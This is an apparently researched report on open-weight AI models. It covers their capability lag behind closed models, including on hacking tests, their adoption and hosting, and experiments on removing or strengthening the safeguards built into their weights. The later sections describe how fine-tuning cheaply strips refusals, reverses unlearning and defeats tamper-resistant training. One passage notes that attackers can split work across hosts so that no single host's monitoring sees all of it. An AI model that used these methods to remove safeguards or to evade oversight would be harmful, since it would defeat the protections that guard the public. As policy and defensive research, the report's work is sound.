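Even when open-weight models lag by only a few months, they can be much less capable than the best closed models. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the lag at that level couldn't be measured because no open-weight model had reached it.

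Past lags also don't reliably predict future ones. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), also from June, extended a line through the lags on one benchmark, and the line reached zero around 3 December. Doubleword joked about the result and then checked 18 benchmarks. On 3 December, Raschka's figure was the 93 days mentioned above.

### Why the estimates differ

Until GLM-5.2 came out, Western analysts broadly agreed that Chinese models were at least six months behind, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities.

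Several groups have since published measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared leading models on four agent benchmarks in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. Mozilla fitted a trend to data on the length of software tasks, and Epoch AI collected its own estimates in *Open-weight models*.

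| Source and date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Agent tasks | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
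| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement about how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models comes from measuring different abilities. Epoch AI's own estimates of the lag range from about three months for general capability to seven for visual reasoning.

Open-weight models also seem to lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but it did worse in the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of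 them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't manage a long plan.

Results also change with each release. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its July result the gap had clearly narrowed. But in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models.

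GLM-5.3 then partly closed that gap. Willison quotes an Anthropic test in which models had to turn software flaws into full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. If the lag in hacking stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive in March or April 2027, about half a year sooner than with a one-year lag. AISI cautions that its measurements can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

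Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. This pattern rests on three cases, and it depends on which model counts as the start of an era.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, estimates each agent's 50% time horizon. This is how long a task takes skilled people when METR expects the agent to succeed at it half the time. Because the horizon is based on how long people take, M3's 24-hour run doesn't give it a 24-hour horizon.

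There is little recent data on open-weight models. The last one added to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, with a horizon of just under an hour. METR has limited capacity, and to test an open-weight model it must first find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the private tasks.

Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag comes from a trend fitted to METR's data, so it probably relies heavily on older open-weight models. Mozilla also estimates that the horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag makes a model's horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of roughly seven. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons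 above 16 hours, so the newest agents will be hard to compare this way.

### Did distillation narrow the gap?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek's distillation of its own specialist models is uncontroversial. The dispute is about companies that collect a rival's outputs against its terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

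Such outputs are fairly easy to buy. Willison describes an investigation into resellers, mostly in China, that sell discounted access to models by pooling accounts. Some abuse free trials or use stolen credit cards. Most buyers want cheap access or a way around regional blocks, but some collect the answers to train other models.

Willison also thinks it is hypocritical for labs to train on unlicensed material and then forbid others to train on their outputs. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison quotes, considers distillation nearly impossible to stop because it consists of ordinary requests to a service. Thompson proposes a US law that would stop companies from banning distillation in their terms, at least for American customers. Such a law would help American open-weight developers compete, but it would also make the abilities of closed models easier to copy.

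How much distillation explains is still unclear. Cloutier and colleagues say it speeds up an older process in which laboratories work out what the leader did and repeat it. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, offers another explanation, which is that Chinese laboratories have far less computing power than American ones but can devote a larger share of it to training because AI adoption started later in China.

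Developers also learn from each other's publications. DeepSeek and MiniMax have described their attention methods in detail, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot released K3's attention code and tools for running agents at scale. Distillation alone is unlikely to explain why K3 beat every closed model in Moonshot's comparison on SWE Marathon, although it could have given K3 a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Distillation probably helped, but it would be risky to assume that blocking it would make open models lag far behind closed ones again.

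### What developers' own scores leave out

Moonshot published 35 benchmark comparisons with K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 wins for K3 over Claude Fable 5, 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 over Claude Opus 4.8. But the models weren't always tested under the same conditions. On several coding tests, Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness and took its rivals' scores from public leaderboards or other companies. On at least one test, Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5 refused, so the result doesn't measure Fable 5 alone.

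Moonshot disclosed these details. The choice of harness doesn't always affect scores much. For example, K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in the official leaderboard's.

Training for the test is harder to detect. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. K3 beat Fable 5 on the team's own combined score, but the team still prefers Fable 5 for daily work. Moonshot itself concedes that K3 is noticeably less pleasant to use than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

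Independent tests, like the developers' own, suggest that the gap in general ability is small. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53.

Developers' scores are least informative about what someone could do with a downloaded copy, because they measure the model as released. An attacker could give it better tools, pay for more attempts or fine-tune it for hacking. AISI didn't try to get the best possible results from the open-weight models it tested, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them. An unsuitable harness can also make a model look weaker than it is. K3's output can become highly unstable if the harness doesn't pass all of the model's earlier reasoning back to it, so a tester who overlooked this could wrongly conclude that K3 lacked a dangerous ability.

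## Who downloads and runs them

Nobody counts the people who run open-weight models. The public evidence comes from download statistics, companies that route customers' requests to models, surveys, and businesses that have described what they use. It shows rapid growth during 2026, much of it in Chinese models. There is little evidence about private use, which is the hardest kind to supervise.

### Downloads

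Hugging Face publishes download counts for the models on its site. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with their rivals in adoption or even passed them. Its main evidence, as reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development*, is that Alibaba's Qwen replaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face in September 2025. By March 2026, Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on the site, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China.

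Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. An automated system may download the same files every time it starts a new server, while a hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Download counts also favor small models, because more people have the hardware to try them. The number of derivatives is a weak measure of use too, since some may be experiments that hardly anyone runs. But it does indicate how far a flaw in one model could spread. Alibaba has no list of who runs the copies.

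### Tokens on OpenRouter and Vercel

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. Its records are better evidence of use than download counts because they measure how many tokens the models process. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, by Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, reports that weekly volume rose from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026.

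Chinese models are widely reported to have risen from 4.5% of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in summer 2026. RedMonk attributes both numbers to a single report, but they seem to come from separate press calculations. The 4.5% is from a CNBC investigation of 7 July, which Park recounts in *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%*. In CNBC's figures, the Chinese share was at least 30% every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46%. The 63% is an estimate by GuruFocus, a financial site, for American companies in the first week of July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports it alongside a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60%.

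CNBC and GuruFocus probably counted different customers or models, although the share could have jumped from 46% to 63% within a few weeks. It is safer to say that Chinese models went from under a tenth of this traffic to around half in a year. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* analysed a year of OpenRouter data and found that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic, so free offers don't explain the rise.

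An older study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), examined more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use by customers worldwide. Chinese open-weight models' share of the total grew from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% within a few months of 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. That share is far above CNBC's enterprise figures for the same year, so businesses may have switched later than other users.

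The Chinese share also differs from the open-weight share. Walker estimates that open-weight models handle about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens and that Chinese laboratories' models handle two thirds of those, or about 40% of all traffic. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models alone handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Usage may have shifted in the two months between these figures, or some of the Chinese models may be closed.

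Vercel, which runs a similar service called AI Gateway, publishes monthly figures for open-weight models. The table combines figures from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and, for September, from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

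| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% to 13% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% |

Open-weight models are cheap, so their share of spending is much smaller than their share of tokens. On OpenRouter they account for 60% of tokens and 26% of spending, which means the average token from a closed model costs about 4.3 times as much as one from an open-weight model. Walker finds that customers use the cheap models for routine work such as sorting text, extracting data and single steps of an agent's job. Agents overtook people as OpenRouter's main source of tokens on 6 February, two days before the start of CNBC's unbroken run of weeks above 30%. The timing may be a coincidence, but agents use a lot of tokens, so price matters more to the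 people who run them.

A few customers can change these token shares a lot. In June, open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). A month later, a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on the gateway.

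Both services also attract developers who like to switch between models. JDN points out that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a large cloud provider, and those purchases don't appear in OpenRouter's data. RAND (2026), a research institute, instead counted visits to the websites of major American and Chinese models and found that the American ones dominated. Website visits mostly reflect people chatting with a model, so the RAND result is compatible with Chinese models having a large share among developers who want cheap tokens.

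### Companies that have switched

In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies said they plan to use more open-weight models over the next year. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports the survey without giving its sample size. These are only plans, but some companies have already adopted open-weight models. The digital bank Revolut switched 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs fell by 90%. SAP, a German software company, replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with open-weight ones.

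Revolut's experience shows that a large engineering team can switch to an open-weight model, but it is little evidence of how many have. Companies that save 90% have more reason to announce it than companies that tried an open-weight model and went back. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many accounts of a Chinese lead in AI mistake examples for the overall picture.

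### The House chairs' investigation

In April 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives, began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results on 20 November. Their staff got documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, federal agencies and academics.

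The chairs found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the chairs see no American open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. They also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that Beijing promotes open release to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Finally, they found that the risks grow as the models improve, because the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

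The evidence on why companies adopt these models is fairly strong, because it comes from the companies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash gave lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. DoorDash's researchers had found that both K2.6 and Anthropic's closed Fable 5 performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models they had relied on before. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered only "limited flexibility".

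Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, notes that the chairs put the per-token price of American models at up to 30 times that of Chinese ones, but didn't work out what it costs a company to run a model itself. The 30-fold figure is also a maximum, so most comparisons would give a smaller difference.

Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, especially since at least one came to the committees' attention by publicly describing its use of a Chinese model. The chairs therefore also rely on OpenRouter data, in which 60% of American token requests in August went to open-weight models. They warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because companies can run them privately.

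The finding that use is hard to track seems right, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies then buy. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, so programmers who chose Composer were using a modified Chinese model under another name. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

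Uren finds the chairs' warning about hidden risks vague and points out that any AI system might have flaws that tests miss. DoorDash says it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and puts overlapping guardrails around it. It also checks model files with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. Hashes can reveal tampering after release, but not bad behaviour that the developer trained into the original.

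### How much memory a model needs

Whether someone can run a model privately depends first on memory. The weights take up:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Willison puts Kimi K3's files at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Accelerators, the chips that run large models, often have 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 20 of them. Data centres commonly install these chips in servers of eight, so an operator would need three servers, or 24 chips. That leaves 360 gigabytes for the model's working memory. Newer accelerators with 288 gigabytes would reduce the minimum to six, which fit in one server.

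| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4.5 | 1,560 GB | 20 accelerators with 80 GB each |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4.8 | 595 GB | Two desktops with 512 GB each |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion | 4.5 (assumed) | 66 GB | One desktop with 128 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 4.5 (assumed) | 15 GB | One graphics card with 24 GB |

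Willison expected Kimi K2.5 to run on a pair of Apple Mac Studios because people had already run earlier trillion-parameter Kimi models that way. These desktops cost about $10,000 each when K2.5 came out. Willison has also run a 106-billion-parameter model on a laptop.

A machine that can hold a model may still run it slowly, because it has to read all the active weights from memory for each new token. The Kimi K2 models use 32 billion parameters per token, or about 19 gigabytes at K2.5's precision. A Mac Studio of that type reads roughly 800 gigabytes a second. If each machine holds half the model and they take turns, the pair can produce at most about 42 tokens a second for a single agent, so a million tokens would take more than six hours. One patient user could tolerate that, but it would be far too slow for running hundreds of sub-agents at once.

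### Renting machines or using a host

Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will buy access from a third-party host, a company that runs the model on its own machines but didn't develop it. At release, most hosts charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The alternative is to rent accelerators and install the model on them. If each accelerator cost $2.50 an hour, 24 of them would cost $1,440 a day, which would buy 96 million output tokens or 480 million input tokens from a host. Only a heavy user, or someone with a strong reason for privacy, would rent accelerators.

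The choice of where to run a model also determines who can supervise it. A third-party host receives every request, so it can add external safeguards that a private copy lacks. It can see agents' actions especially well, because each call includes the files the agent has read and the commands it has run. A company that only rents out machines knows who is paying and how much hardware they use, but normally doesn't see what the model is doing. When people run a model on their own computers, no outside company sees any of this.

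Large open-weight models are therefore easier to oversee than their licences suggest, as long as hosts monitor their use. But Walker notes that customers choose where to run a model partly for privacy, and a host that reads their requests could lose them to one that doesn't. Customers also have many options, with 1,342 combinations of model and host on OpenRouter by the autumn of 2026, up from about 330 at the start of the year. An attacker blocked by one host can try another, or split a job among several so that none sees all of it.

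Hosts also fall under different governments. American companies serve 44% of the tokens that OpenRouter customers use on Chinese-built models, so US rules on hosting would leave more than half of that traffic with companies based elsewhere. eWeek adds that a crackdown could push developers towards channels that are harder to monitor. Developers would need a lot of hardware to run K3 themselves, but only a decent graphics card to run a 27-billion-parameter model.

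Differences in model size also distort the usage data. RedMonk observes that Chinese open-weight models tend to be large, while American ones are usually small enough to run on local hardware. People are more likely to use large models through a host, where routers can count the tokens, and small ones on local machines, where usage isn't counted. Router data could therefore understate the total use of Chinese models, as the House chairs warn, while overstating their share of all open-weight use.

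Oversight through hosts may also work only briefly for any given ability. At 4.5 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 would need about 424 gigabytes. Two months later, Qwen3.8-27B nearly matched its general score, and it needs only about 15. The smaller model may well be worse at long, difficult tasks, and one pair of models doesn't establish a rate. But if small models keep catching up even half as quickly, work that now needs a host will move to private desktops within a year or so.

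## Experiments on removing and strengthening built-in safeguards

When someone runs a model on a private desktop, the only protections left are those in the weights. Researchers test these by attacking the model as an adversary would, usually by fine-tuning it, and measuring how much work it takes to restore the unwanted behaviour. No defence has survived every attack. Refusals and other protections that developers add late in training fail quickly. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works much better, but on the models tested so far, an attacker with suitable data could undo this for less than $100.

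In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and picks up most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, including what it refuses. A user who fine-tunes the finished model changes its weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Researchers therefore often measure the strength of a defence by the number of fine-tuning steps or tokens needed to undo it.

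### Refusals wear off

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. Tse and colleagues class this as an accident risk because commonly used datasets can cause it. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork could unintentionally make it less safe. Fine-tuning probably has this effect because it changes the same weights that refusals depend on, and ordinary examples don't train the model to keep refusing.

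It is hard to measure how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 school maths problems and then give it 420 harmful requests. They also give it 350 harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look safe. Another AI model judges the answers, because software that searches for typical refusal phrases misses many refusals once fine-tuning has changed how a model writes. Studies that relied on such searches may have overstated how much safety their models lost.

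Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI researchers trained a version to comply with unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that refusals fell to nearly 0% while scores on general benchmarks held up. Most people who want such a model can download one instead of training it themselves. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of models on Hugging Face deliberately stripped of safeguards at about 7,000.

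### Unlearning leaves the knowledge in place

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, so that it can't help with harmful tasks even if it stops refusing. One method, RMU, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. RMU trains the model to produce activations close to a random pattern when the text concerns a forbidden subject, and to keep its original activations on other subjects. Circuit breaking is similar, but it pushes the activations for harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one.

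These methods appear effective until someone tampers with the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking suppressed biological knowledge about as well as leaving it out of the training data. But the protection quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biothreats.

The best explanation for why unlearning is easy to reverse comes from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses them. An unlearning method only has to change the model's behaviour on a limited set of texts, and a thin wrapper is enough to do that. The facts stay in the weights, so an attacker only has to undo the wrapper, which is much quicker than teaching the model the subject from scratch.

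People who propose such defences often report that the defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, however, the best result that has held up when other teams attacked it is only several hundred steps. Small changes in an attack's settings can decide whether it works, and a defence's inventors have less reason than outsiders to keep searching for settings that break it.

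### Practising against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training assumes that someone will fine-tune the model and tries to prepare it. The best-known version is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. It places one optimisation inside another. The inner one acts as the attacker. It takes a copy of the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples. The outer one acts as the defender. It measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The defender also has to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, because a model that can't do anything is trivially safe. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

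L_keep(θ) + λ × L_attack(A(θ))

A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack. L_keep is high when ordinary abilities decline, L_attack is high when the attack succeeds, and λ sets how much resistance matters relative to usefulness. Training repeats this with various attacks.

TAR needs a lot of computation because every adjustment by the defender requires a simulated attack. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason and because it was delicate. They cite two independent studies in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

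A defence trained on simulated attacks may also fail against types of attack it wasn't trained on. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and SEAM, another defence against fine-tuning, with two attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests from less than 10% to between 16% and 97%. The harmful knowledge was still in the model, and the attacks drew it out.

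The same paper proposes a defence called ART, which adds one of these attacks to the simulation. ART lowered the success rate in every setting and made TAR more robust when the two were combined, but no defence returned the rate to its level without an attack. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a wider range of attacks might help further, although each new kind makes training more expensive and an attacker needs only one that the developer left out.

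### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

If a model never learned a subject, removing its safeguards can't expose knowledge of that subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents related to biological threats and some without.

The researchers filtered the training documents in two stages. A simple program first checked each document for key terms that an AI model had drawn from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then screened the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. For their strictest model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total,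 including a fair amount of harmless science.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to bioweapons research. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though filtering did not affect their general knowledge.

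The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, which matters because many companies adapt models for ordinary reasons.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data more precisely, by blanking out individual words and phrases instead of deleting whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because dangerous abilities would be hard to measure in small models. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they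 deleted whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. Token filtering was also ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did. This is evidence against a reasonable worry about filtering, that a model might need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise when it should refuse.

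O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models can use facts supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and paired each with a research abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

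Filtering also seems to remove knowledge but not general tendencies. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that detailed technical facts come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact.

### What happened with gpt-oss

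Wallace and colleagues reached a much less encouraging result on filtering. OpenAI had screened gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the cut's effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data the company hadn't reduced in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing and then gave them biology tests, on which the two performed about equally.

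This doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject entirely, while OpenAI left half of the affected data in place. A model may learn a fact as well from fifty exposures as from a hundred. The gpt-oss comparison also provides little evidence about OpenAI's screen for hazardous material, because the two models differed in the halving. Nor was the comparison a controlled experiment. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise matching models, while gpt-oss and o4-mini could differ in many ways that OpenAI hasn't described.

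The tests differ too. WMDP-Bio mostly tests knowledge of particular facts, while OpenAI's tests included finding errors in laboratory procedures, which a strong reasoner might manage with less specialised knowledge. Filtering may therefore become less useful as models get better at reasoning, but nobody has yet run the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on a model that reasons as well as gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues point out that the result might be partly reassuring, because if doubling the biology data made no difference, an attacker who trains gpt-oss on more of it may not gain much either.

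Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering depends on how developers do it, and complain that model cards often don't say how much data a company removed. Without those details, a developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence of safety, since "we filtered for hazardous biology" could describe either of these experiments.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

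Casper and colleagues suggested in March 2026 that defences might last longer if developers applied them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tried this in November in *DETER* (2026). They also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 normal training steps, they trained for one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical of these documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text.

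The experiment measured resistance as the number of tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 170,000 | 390,000 | 3 times |
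| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, while unlearning afterwards added little at any size. The trend is promising, but the researchers used a gentler setting for the largest model, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the others. They also trained each model only once. The side effects were small on general text but larger in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

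In an alternative version, normal training and suppression shared the optimiser's memory of past updates. The finished model seemed to know far less about medicine, but it regained nearly all of the extra lost knowledge within the first few steps of an attack. This version resisted attacks no better overall and did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. A developer who tested the model only before an attack would have judged this version the stronger defence.

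Teaching a model false information hasn't worked well. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite biology papers with errors and added them to the training data. This often increased the models' knowledge of the real subject, perhaps because they still learned its vocabulary from the faulty papers. Glarou and Jaggi's method pushes a model away from the right answer. They also tested six alternatives, several of which trained the model to predict specified output in place of medical text, and none worked as well.

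### The price of undoing a defence

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a full attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. They treat the attack's 10,000 steps as roughly the number needed to restore the lost performance.

They also ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins, which made them worse at predictions about viruses but not about other organisms. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

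The table compares the cost of undoing each defence with the cost of training the model. The dollar figures for training are rough estimates that assume the same hardware prices and efficiency as for the attack. They leave out staff, data and failed runs.

| Experiment | Model size | Undoing the defence | Training the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens, $50 | 550 billion tokens, $90,000 | 0.06% |
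| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $19,000 | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion | 100,000 tokens | 21 billion tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens | 21 billion tokens | 0.01% |

The ratios vary so much partly because the researchers defined success differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted an attack as successful once the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model might reach that point by learning the papers' style and vocabulary before it has learned many facts. On medical exam questions, their suppressed models still scored lower than the models that were only filtered, even after a considerably longer attack.

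Even by the most favourable measure, undoing a defence costs less than half a percent of what it cost to train the model. Removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 cost under $200. Undoing filtering costs about the same in a model a tenth of the size, so filtering is much stronger than refusal training, but a determined attacker could afford to undo either.

It is unclear whether larger models will be better protected. In the protein experiment, the cost of recovery rose from about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters to $15 at 650 million and up to $79 at 3 billion. Recovery also took more tokens in the larger models, because filtering had left them with more to regain. Glarou and Jaggi saw no such rise with filtering alone. The largest of these models is much smaller than the agents people now download. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion parameters for each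 token. If 305 million tokens were enough to undo a filter in a model like that, the computation would cost about $300 at the same rates, though the attacker would need many more machines at once. The true cost could easily be ten times higher, but a small group could still afford it.

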